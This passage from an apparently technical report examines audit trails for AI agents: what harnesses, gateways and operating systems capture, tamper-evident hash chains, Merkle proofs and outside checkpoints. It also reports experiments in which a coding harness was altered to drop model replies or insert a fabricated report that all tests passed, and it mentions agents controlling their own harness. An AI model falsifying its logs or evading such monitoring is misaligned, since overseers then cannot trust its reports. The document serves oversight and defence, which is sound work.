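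Aegis recorded the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call it intercepted. For delegated calls, it recorded the immediate caller and session but not the full chain behind them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, describes a similar limit for gateways that handle model requests. These gateways can log which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not the planning, document searches and tool work that stay inside the application. TrueFoundry, which published the post on its site, sells such a gateway, so the admission is more credible than most vendors' claims.

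Operating-system capture comes from general software monitoring. On Linux, a mechanism called eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside the system's core. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common monitoring formats and tools, released version 1.0 of a tool that uses eBPF to monitor running applications without changing their source code. It was not designed specifically for agents. Such a tool might show that the office agent's machine contacted a mail server at 15:40:07 and again at 15:41:30, but not whose request led to the second connection. Encryption may also hide what that connection contained.

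For an agent that can send emails or spend money, logging at both the harness and a gateway is a sensible minimum. The gateway helps only if the agent can't reach its tools without it, so the operator should keep the mail server's password in the gateway, not in the harness. Operating-system capture is worth adding if the agent can run code, because code can do almost anything without a tool call. If the harness doesn't control the gateway or operating-system record, an auditor can also use that record as an independent check on the harness's log.

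### How to link them

Events from several capture points are of little use unless an investigator can tell which ones belong together. Timestamps alone do not show this, because an agent may make several calls at once and clocks on different machines disagree. Systems therefore attach correlation identifiers, which are labels that related entries share. In the example, `run=r-77` appears on every event in the task, and `retry_of=1039` connects the email to the blocked attempt.

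Other identifiers connect a run to the system's wider history. Ojewale and colleagues give every event the same core fields, including an event number, time, system, actor and type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Someone who starts from a bad email can then find the deployment that produced it, and from there the evaluation and approval of that version.

An identifier can connect records on different machines only if it is sent with the request. When the support agent asks the office agent to send the email, it must pass on the run's identifier or a reference to its own log entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a fingerprint of the requesting agent's entry, `parent=#e91b` in the example, so that the two companies in a dispute can confirm they mean the same request. They also number events in the order the recorder received them and label those that ran at the same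 time, so that a reader doesn't take event 1041 for the cause of event 1042 when the two merely overlapped.

Even a well-linked log can omit what a step relied on. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did, so an investigator has to infer which earlier results it used. The context field partly fills this gap by listing event 1035 as a source for the email.

Fingerprints such as #e91b work only if everyone writes the record exactly the same way, because a hash function operates on characters, not their meaning. With spaces removed, the toy hash function from the first section gives 702 for "to lee by obi" and 806 for "by obi to lee". Both contain the same information, but a checker that received the fields in the other order would report tampering.

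The remedy is a fixed serialisation, which gives each record exactly one written form. JSON, the most common text format for logs, allows fields in any order, several ways of writing the same number (1.0 or 1) and more than one encoding of a letter like é. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic version of CBOR, a compact binary format, which fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. In their tests, the structured CBOR records were 75% larger than plain JSON entries (476 bytes against 272) but faster to write. An operator who prefers JSON can keep the exact text that was hashed, but this works only if nobody reformats it before the auditor receives it.

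Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether structured records help an investigator find information. They planted failures in simulated agent runs and compared text search in a plain JSON log with lookups by field, measuring precision, the share of results that are relevant. A text search for the policy check that evaluated a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was right, a precision of 0.013. A text search to find out whether another agent had delegated the command returned all 13 delegation events, again with one right answer, a precision of 0.077. Lookups by field scored 1.0 on both. On an easier question, about which environment the agent had worked in, text search had a precision of 0.5.

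The workloads were synthetic, each result comes from a single run, and the researchers wrote the queries themselves. They acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the search method. An engineer who loaded the plain JSON log into a database could also filter it by field and might do nearly as well on some questions, although no search method can find a delegation that the log doesn't contain.

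### OpenTelemetry's conventions

An operator can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the things that software reports. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, with a start and an end, and links the spans for one task into a trace. Under the conventions for generative AI, an agent's run is a span called `invoke_agent`, with further spans for model requests and tool calls. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, that cover how to pass the trace's identifier from one program to the next.

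The conventions are still unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and labels them "Development". The repository had no official release as of 21 August. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, described them as not yet stable and warned that when a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters by the old name may lose part of its data without an error message.

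Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). If a six-month log spans that update, an auditor who searches for only one name will miss the entries that use the other. It helps if each entry includes the version of the conventions it follows.

An audit trail also needs more than the conventions' minimum. In the version before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* required only two fields for every agent run, the type of operation and the model's provider. It required the agent's version and the conversation's identifier when they were available. Recording messages was opt-in, which is sensible for privacy but means that a log with default settings may not contain the text of the email. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to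 save money. A 10% sample is enough for measuring response times, but if it's the only record, nobody will be able to look up the run behind nine out of ten complaints.

*Traccia* (2026) extends OpenTelemetry traces with a risk class under the AI Act, fingerprints of inputs and outputs, and reviewers' identities, decisions and comments. This is a reasonable way to reuse monitoring that a company already has. But the paper's claim that raw telemetry becomes compliance data "without any gap" goes too far, because the fingerprints can't reveal a call that the trace never recorded, and someone still has to decide whether the system is high-risk.

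Coverage also depends on who writes the instrumentation, the code that produces the spans. Each agent framework needs its own instrumentation, which needs updating when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes testing a team of AI agents that do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the final code. This could reduce the engineering work that coverage requires. It also means that an AI system may write the code that records what other AI systems do, so the audit trail should include the engineers' review.

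### Decisions that engineering logs omit

Monitoring tools record what software does, so they miss most of what managers decide. Ojewale and colleagues address this with a framework that covers a language model's lifecycle, from training data and the choice of a base model through adaptation, testing and deployment to monitoring in use. At each stage, the audit trail records decisions as well as technical events. For example, it records who chose the base model, for what purpose and under which licence restrictions, and who authorised a release, for which users and on what conditions.

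In the hiring example, no provision of the Act expressly required anyone to record that a manager had allowed the agent to send rejections without review. As an approval event, the decision might look like this (again with invented values):

```
type=Approval   2028-01-14T09:12:30Z   owner=r.lind, head of recruitment
decision     send rejections without human review
applies to   hiring-agent 3.1, deployment=warehouse-jobs
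conditions   scores below 30 only, until 2028-06-30
reason       backlog of 900 applications
documents    risk assessment RA-12
```

The scope and conditions let software check the agent's actions against the entry. If the agent rejected someone with a score of 41 in March, or anyone at all without review in July, the software could detect that the approval didn't cover the rejection. A waiver needs an end date even more, because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent when nobody has to renew them.

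Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small command-line tool that prompts users for these details and adds the answers to the same log as the technical events. Its weakness is that someone has to remember to use it. They suggest that stricter rules for high-risk systems could require an approval before any deployment is complete. A release program could enforce this by stopping until it finds the approval.

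They also want the trail to include the logging settings and the retention period. A gap in the log is easier to interpret if the previous entry shows that an administrator turned logging off for maintenance.

Nian and colleagues criticise this framework for recording the model's lifecycle instead of the agent's run. Its events include the start of fine-tuning and the end of a deployment, but not individual tool calls, retries or handoffs between agents. The criticism is fair, and the two kinds of record complement each other. The eight fields can show that the agent rejected an applicant at 10:15, and the approval event, linked to them by the deployment identifier, shows who had allowed it to do so.

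### What happens between people and the agent

A log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors could still miss the reason for a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such records are "conformance-insufficient" when people and a high-risk AI system work together. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns between the people and the system, such as when nobody is sure who has the final say, a reviewer stops reviewing, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. The paper calls the missing evidence the interaction-trace gap.

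Its proposed schema would record transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, points where a person exercised oversight, corrections of misunderstandings, signs that both sides meant the same thing, and who was responsible for the final decision. In hiring, the declared role might be "advises the recruiter". If recruiters accepted 498 of the agent's last 500 recommendations, most of them within three seconds, its observed role would be closer to making the decision. Each entry in an ordinary log would still look normal, because it would show a score, an approval and a name.

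Article 12 probably doesn't require any of this, since it covers events that software records automatically and prescribes hardly any fields. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes the more cautious position that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but that Article 14 gives a stronger reason to record more. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and a company that can't show what its reviewers saw and decided will struggle to prove that such oversight was possible. This seems the better reading, and a company that follows it would keep much the same log.

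The evidence for the schema is thin. The paper illustrates it with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Neither example tests whether investigators reach better conclusions with such records. Some items are also hard to record automatically. Software can record that a recruiter had an application open for three seconds, but not whether the recruiter had already read it on paper, and a log of every employee's reading time is a form of workplace surveillance that data protection law may restrict. Transfers of authority and ownership of the final decision are easier to record and less intrusive, so an operator could reasonably start with those.

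## Making later changes to the record detectable

Even a log with all the right fields is weak evidence if its owner can change it without being detected. Suppose the office agent asks a manager to approve an email, the manager refuses, a bug in the harness sends the email anyway, and the mail server accepts it. The log entries, shortened to one word each, are "ask", "no", "send" and "done". If the recipient later complains, the log's owner could change "no" to "ok" and make the system's fault look like the manager's carelessness.

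Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from altering or destroying records in its own custody, and instead try to make the tampering detectable.

### Linking the entries in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. In the formula below, e is an entry, h its fingerprint, j the entry's number and H the hash function, and ‖ means "followed by":

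```
h(0) = 000
h(j) = H( h(j-1) ‖ e(j) )
```

The toy hash function from the first section can imitate this by starting from the previous fingerprint instead of from zero. Entry 1, "ask", gives 071, so the calculation for the next entry, "no", starts from 71. Adding 14 for n and multiplying by 37 gives 3145, which is cut to its last three digits, 145. Adding 15 for o and multiplying by 37 gives 5920, so the new fingerprint is 920.

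| Entry | Original word | Fingerprint | Word after the edit | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ask | 071 | ask | 071 |
| 2 | no | 920 | ok | 141 |
| 3 | send | 758 | send | 339 |
| 4 | done | 828 | done | 369 |

Editing entry 2 changes the fingerprints calculated for it and every later entry, even though the words in entries 3 and 4 stay the same. If someone changes the word in entry 2 but not the stored fingerprints, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 141 for that entry where the log has 920. Replacing the 920 with 141 only moves the mismatch to entry 3.

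A forger might look for a different log that also ends in 828. With three-digit fingerprints this is easy. For real hash functions, Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that it is infeasible as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The proof walks backwards from the end. If two logs share a final fingerprint but differ somewhere, then at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output. (The proof is a little quick about logs of different lengths, because the walk can reach the start of the shorter log without finding such a step. Storing the number of entries next to the final fingerprint closes the gap.)

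However, the operator can replace the old fingerprints with 141, 339 and 369, which form a valid chain. It therefore doesn't need another log that ends in 828. Recalculating the fingerprints takes a computer a few seconds at most, even for 100,000 entries.

### Giving a checkpoint to someone else

The company can make such changes detectable by giving its auditor the latest fingerprint before anyone has a reason to falsify the log. Suppose it sent the auditor the checkpoint "4 entries, 828" at 16:00, an hour before the complaint. The rewritten log ends in 369, so it doesn't match. The auditor can detect this without keeping a copy of the log, by comparing the checkpoint with the log the company later presents.

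A mismatch shows that something in the first four entries has changed, but not what. If the auditor also received 071 after entry 1, the change must come after that entry. Frequent checkpoints therefore help locate a change and leave the operator less time to make one. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, designs a gateway that chains its decisions about an agent's tool calls and periodically has the checkpoints timestamped. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator can still suppress entries before the next checkpoint, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that co-signs.

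Somebody also has to compare the log with the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach argue that if an operator knows nobody will ever audit a new entry, the log is not tamper-evident for that entry, whatever hashes it contains.

### Protecting old entries from an intruder

The entries written since the last checkpoint are the easiest to change. Forward-secure logging protects many of them against an intruder who takes over the logging machine. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme for machines, such as electronic wallets, that contact a trusted computer only occasionally.

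The two machines share a secret key at the start. For each entry, the logging machine then:

1. adds the entry to a hash chain;
2. uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new fingerprint, which nobody can produce without that key;
3. hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key for good.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 2 finds the third key on the machine but can't feasibly work back to the second, because a cryptographic hash function is practically impossible to reverse. The toy function is easy to reverse, so it would be useless here. To change "no" to "ok" undetected, the intruder would need the second key to make a new code. The trusted computer can detect a code made without that key, because it still has the first key and can derive all the others from it. An intruder who breaks in between steps 2 and 3 gets the key for the entry just written,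 so that entry is unprotected.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied this property in a 1997 technical report under the name forward integrity. It does not protect entries written after the intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder can then write anything with valid codes. The intruder can also delete earlier entries but cannot replace them, and the trusted computer detects the loss when the machines next communicate. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry and then erase the last key, so that a shortened log is recognisable.

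They also acknowledge that none of this is necessary if the machine always has a fast and reliable connection, because it can then send each entry to the trusted computer as it is written. An office agent is online whenever it works, so a remote copy is the simpler choice for most agents.

Forward security does little against the operator, because a company that runs both machines has the first key and can recalculate every code. Crosby and Wallach object that the older model assumes the logger is honest until someone compromises it, whereas it may be dishonest from the start. Forward-secure keys can protect a company's log against outsiders, or against an agent that gains control of its own harness, but a customer who distrusts the company can't rely on them.

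### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

Checking only part of a hash chain is awkward. To prove to the recipient's lawyer that the refusal is in a log of 100,000 entries, the operator would have to supply every later entry so the lawyer could recalculate the chain up to the checkpoint. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one randomly chosen event with a hash chain might take 800 megabytes of data. Their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

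A Merkle tree starts with a separate fingerprint for each entry. The software hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, is left. The toy function can hash a pair by treating the two fingerprints as two letters. For 071 and 721, it multiplies 71 by 37 to get 2,627 and keeps the last three digits, 627. It then adds 721, multiplies by 37 to get 49,876, and keeps 876.

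```
                368
            /         \
         876           652
        /   \         /   \
      071   721     638   790
      ask   no      send  done
```

The operator gives the root, 368, to the auditor as a checkpoint. To show later that "no" is in the log, the operator gives the lawyer an inclusion proof, here the numbers 071 and 652. The lawyer hashes "no" to get 721, combines 071 with 721 to get 876, and combines 876 with 652 to get 368, which matches the auditor's copy. The same steps with "ok" give 681, which doesn't match. The lawyer doesn't need to read the other three entries.

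*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that an inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 17 levels can hold 131,072 entries, and a proof for one event among 100,000 takes 17 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that proof is 544 bytes long. A proof for one event in a batch of 100 takes only 7 hashes, or 224 bytes, because 7 levels can hold 128 entries.

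Smaller batches give shorter proofs but more roots. At 100 events per batch, 100,000 events produce 1,000 roots, and someone could delete a whole batch along with its root. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose recorder uses batches of this size, therefore chain the roots too. They calculate R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)), where M(t) is the root of batch t, and use R(t) as the checkpoint, so a missing batch breaks the chain of checkpoints.

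Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a tree over 100,000 records and signed its root in 97 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor. Checking was also fast, taking 4 microseconds (millionths of a second) to verify one inclusion proof and another 26 to verify the signature.

Without precautions, someone could present a pair of fingerprints from the middle of the tree as an entry. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, prevents this by putting one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair before hashing them. A second problem arises when a level of the tree has an odd number of items. Some software, including Beshane's and the recorder, duplicates the last item, so a log of three entries can have the same root as a log in which the third entry appears twice.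 Beshane signs the number of entries along with the root to distinguish such logs.

### Checking that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log. The auditor also needs to know that a later version still contains everything in the earlier one. Suppose the agent asks about a different email and the manager approves it, adding the entries "ask" and "ok". These two combine to 053, and the root of the six-entry log is 753.

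The auditor already has the old root, 368. The operator sends 053, and the auditor combines 368 with 053 to get 753. This consistency proof establishes that the first four entries are the same in both versions, without revealing them. If the operator had changed "no" to "ok" in the meantime, the new root would be 250, and with a real hash function the operator could not find a proof connecting 368 to 250.

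The example is unusually short because the old log had four entries, a power of two. In general, the number of hashes is at most the height of the tree plus one (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*). For 100,000 entries, that is at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

An operator can still keep two logs, one with "no" for the manager and one with "ok" for the regulator. Each has its own roots and valid proofs, so neither reader notices anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can get round their checks by showing different versions to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

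The defence is for readers to compare roots. Crosby and Wallach want anyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on to auditors at once, and assume that at least one auditor is honest. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* adds that it is hard to keep showing readers different logs. Each reader requires later versions to extend what they have already seen, so the operator has to maintain both logs forever, and a single comparison between the two exposes it. If the operator signed the roots, it can't plausibly blame anyone else unless it claims that someone stole its key.

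### Where to keep the checkpoints

Checkpoints are small enough to send by email, and Schneier and Kelsey considered reading a 20-digit hash over the telephone. Deciding who should receive the checkpoints is harder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log that the operator controls may be tamper-evident but doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

| Place | Whom one must trust | Cost per event | Main weakness |
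| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage | Mostly the storage itself | Outsiders must still trust the operator if it runs the storage |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Low | The operator can timestamp two versions and show only one |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless readers compare roots | Low | The parties must agree on a log beforehand |
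| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not rewrite its past | Medium | Outsiders must know which account is the operator's |

The ratings "low" and "medium" are from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who compared the options on paper and tested only the blockchain.

The American broker-dealer rule long required electronic records to be kept in write-once storage, which is designed to be unalterable. It is the only option in the table that can hold the whole log as well as the checkpoints, so it is the only one that helps prevent a loss as well as detect it. Much write-once storage is ordinary disks with software that blocks changes, and an insider with full access may be able to bypass that software. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

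A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format. The authority never sees the log. After the complaint arrives at 17:00, the company can't obtain a token for "ok" that is dated 16:00. But a token shows only that a certain hash existed at a certain time. A company that expected trouble could have had both versions timestamped at 16:00 and thrown away the inconvenient token. The auditor should therefore receive each token when the authority issues it. (In the EU, timestamps from a qualified provider also have a special legal status.)

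A transparency log publishes its entries in a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect, so if a company submitted two conflicting checkpoints, both would be visible. The company can't use the existing Certificate Transparency logs, because they accept only certificates from recognised issuers. It needs a log that takes other data and has an operator both sides of a later dispute accept.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend according to fixed rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues store only the 32-byte checkpoint and a reference to the previous checkpoint on the blockchain. The first checkpoint submitted for a batch counts, and a conflicting later one from the same account is evidence of misconduct. They argue that this is the only option that requires no prior agreement between the parties. This is slightly overstated, because the operator must announce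 in advance which account and which program on the blockchain it uses. Otherwise it could keep a second history under another account.

Checkpointing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network that bundles its transactions before settling them on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates are based on the computing charge for 100 checkpoints, measured on a test network and converted into dollars at assumed prices. They are only a rough guide because transaction fees and currency prices fluctuate.

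| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints at one event per second | Cost for 100,000 events, cheap network | Cost on Ethereum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost depends on the number of checkpoints, not on how many events each one covers. But an agent that produces only 20 events a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, and the operator could rewrite all of them before the checkpoint. A checkpoint every minute, regardless of activity, would cost about $99 for 30 days at the same assumed prices. Kao suggests separate checkpoints for high-stakes decisions and batches for routine ones, which by that estimate would cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100.

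If a company and a customer already trust the same auditor, a timestamping authority plus an automatic message to the auditor is probably enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and reserve the blockchain for organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party.

### Measured overhead and detection

To measure the overhead, Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, such as file edits, database queries and approvals. They started with plain JSON logging and added one layer at a time, repeating each test 30 times with different simulated data.

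| Configuration | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain JSON | 20.3 microseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | 272 |
| Structured record | 6.0 microseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 477 |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 |
| With blockchain checkpoints | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 |

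The full system uses 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper's summary mistakenly presents the totals as the amounts added. A log of 100,000 events would take up 51 megabytes instead of 27. Every hundredth event is much slower because it completes a batch, so the software must build the tree and sign the checkpoint. This takes 30 milliseconds, not including the time to send the checkpoint over the network, which a real system would do in the background.

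Other prototypes give similar figures. Kao's took 28.4 microseconds to produce a signed record of an event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding an item to a list in memory, but the software still recorded about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core. Hashing therefore adds practically no delay when a model takes seconds to respond.

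Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions, including the last two, and created forks, which are second versions of the log that branch off the first. The table shows the share of attempts that each configuration detected, and there were no false alarms.

| Attack | Plain JSON | Hash chain | Merkle batches | Blockchain checkpoints |
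| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain scored 90% because it missed changes at one position in ten, the final event. Each entry in the recorder contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so no entry contains the fingerprint of the last. The Merkle root also covers the last event, so adding batches raises the figure to 100%.

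These percentages come from a test in which the simulated attacker changed events but didn't recalculate the later hashes. An operator that recalculated them, as in the four-entry example, would pass the hash-chain check every time, and would also pass the Merkle check if it could replace the stored roots. Only the last column describes protection against the operator. The detection test was a single run at ten positions, so it mainly confirms that the software's behavior matches the mathematical prediction.

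### When a record is safely stored

All of these mechanisms protect only entries that already exist. When a program writes an entry, the operating system usually keeps it in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. If the power fails just after the harness sends the email, the record of that email may be lost. A hash chain won't reveal the loss, because the surviving entries still form a valid chain.

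Beshane mainly argues that a system can't guarantee a record will survive a crash if it acknowledges the action before storing the record. Background queues and cryptographic proofs don't change this. An earlier paper on the same system claimed good performance for recording in the background, but the released software did not reproduce the figures. Beshane rebuilt the software around the choice between acknowledging an action early and guaranteeing that its record survives.

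The new prototype checks each request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. In buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system and returns at once, with a receipt marked `durable=false`. In the two synchronised modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record is on the disk, and marks the receipt `durable=true`. Beshane measured each mode in 20 rounds of 1,000 requests, here with four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

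| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy check, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised record | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

Requests that waited for the disk took about 113 times as long as buffered ones. With four threads, much of the 16 milliseconds per request was spent queueing, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A synchronised request took about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 requests per second.

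*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a memory system for agents. A write with all its governance checks took 10.43 milliseconds at the median, and 17.2 on a newly created store. The two checks timed separately took less than 0.05 milliseconds together. An encrypted journal that makes the write durable took most of the remaining time.

The 48 microseconds measured for the flight recorder almost certainly don't include waiting for the disk. An operator who needs records to survive a crash should allow milliseconds for each one, which is still a short delay for an agent that sends emails. At 242 records per second, one log could store about 870,000 records an hour. A busier service could write several waiting records to the disk together, though each would wait slightly longer.

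It makes sense to wait until the record is on disk before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or a payment, and to buffer the records of harmless steps such as searches. Beshane's prototype would need two logs for this, because each log has one fixed mode. The operator also has to decide what happens when the disk fails. The prototype stops accepting requests, which protects the record from a gap in its numbering but also stops the service.

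`durable=true` is reliable only if the disk and the operating system report correctly, and it doesn't mean that a second copy exists elsewhere. If the only disk is destroyed, a checkpoint on a blockchain will still prove that the log existed, but nobody will be able to read the log.

The receipt is useful beyond crashes because a customer who keeps it can later demand the matching record and an inclusion proof, which an operator who has deleted the record can't produce. Certificate Transparency logs similarly return a signed promise to include each certificate within a fixed time, and a broken promise is evidence against the log. Beshane acknowledges that receipts don't stop an operator from restoring an older, shorter copy of the whole log or keeping two versions, unless customers compare what they hold or an outside witness keeps the checkpoints.

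### Which mechanism detects which attack

In the table, "outside checkpoint" means one that an independent party received before the attack and later compares with the log.

| What happens | Hash chain alone | Forward-secure keys | Outside checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders old entries and leaves the later hashes alone | Detected, except perhaps at the last entry | Detected | Detected if the checkpoint covers the entries |
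| Someone edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | Missed | Detected if the editor lacks the old keys | Detected if the checkpoint covers the entry |
| Someone cuts off the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the log should have a closing entry | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
| The operator shows different versions to different people | Missed | Missed | Detected if they compare checkpoints or the checkpoints are public |
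| An intruder writes false entries after taking over | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A crash destroys an entry before it reaches the disk | Missed | Missed | Missed, but waiting for the disk prevents the loss |
| The harness never records an event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

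## Testing whether the record is complete and true

A checkpoint held by an outsider can show that nobody has changed a log since a certain time, but not that the entries were true when the harness wrote them or that every event has an entry.

Financial auditors have long treated the truth and completeness of a record as separate questions. Zhao and colleagues point out that auditing standards distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). To test completeness, auditors start with evidence the company didn't write, such as a third party's confirmation, and check that the books record the same event. There is usually no such outside evidence to check an agent's log against.

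### Sealed logs with false or missing entries

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can detect a log that the harness itself has falsified. They added one to aider, a harness for programming tasks, and then modified aider to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a fabricated closing report from the model that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid on all 28 runs, because it correctly covered whatever aider had written.

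They also found a harness that loses log entries without any interference. SWE-agent, which is widely used in research on coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, it rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 ordinary runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the logs of 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were simultaneous calls and 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

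The refused calls never took effect, so this is less serious than a missing email. But an auditor needs these entries to tell whether an agent kept attempting something forbidden. The size of the gap also depended on the model. By the researchers' stricter automated count, SWE-agent's log was misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator who switches models should therefore test the log again, even if the harness hasn't changed.

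Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three had a log to which the software only adds entries, in one case with a checksum that the same software calculates.

Language models examined the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave partial credit to the last, aider. People then re-judged aider and ruled that it had no such record. They didn't check the other 15 for this property, so a verdict could be wrong, though anyone who knows of a counterexample can point to the code. The audit also could not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

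Signatures by the harness, the software that runs the tools, help detect tool calls that a model has invented. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the harness signs a receipt for each call. The model doesn't have the signing key, so if it reports a search that never took place, there is no valid receipt for it. But the harness also performs the calls and stores the receipts, so the receipts can't expose a faulty harness.

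### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a false log can be recognised by reading it closely. They removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 115 logs, and refined the changes until a model that saw the original and altered copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged single copies, without the other for comparison.

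| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Genuine logs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine logs as suspect. Claude Sonnet 5 was probably the most useful model because it raised few false alarms, although it missed half the alterations.

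Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether a log was a faithful account of the run, it doubted 5 of 13 honest logs and 7 of 14 logs from which aider had left out a reply. But it doubted the invented report of passing tests all 14 times, because the log contained no output from any such tests.

The three models still correctly identified from the logs the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overrated their evidence, classing 87% to 96% of the passages they quoted as resting on more than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check put the share at 41% to 69%. An AI-written audit report could therefore identify the fault correctly but greatly overstate how well the log supports that finding. A stronger model may detect more contradictions, but no model can tell from the log that someone has removed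 an entry if no other trace of it remains there.

### Adding a second writer

A harness has to contact the model to get the next step and act on its environment to carry that step out, regardless of what it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues added a second recorder at both of these boundaries. It logged every request to the model and every reply, along with every program that started and every file that changed in the environment. A process outside the harness's control kept these entries in a separate ledger.

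Software then checks each ledger entry against the harness's log, and each log entry against the ledger. An entry missing from the log is an omission, and one missing from the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. Both checks are necessary. In the aider test, the first found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented reports, but neither found any errors of the other kind.

The comparison looks for exact text, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. For each log format, it needs a set of rules (15 to 26 lines of code in this study) to split the log into comparable pieces. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

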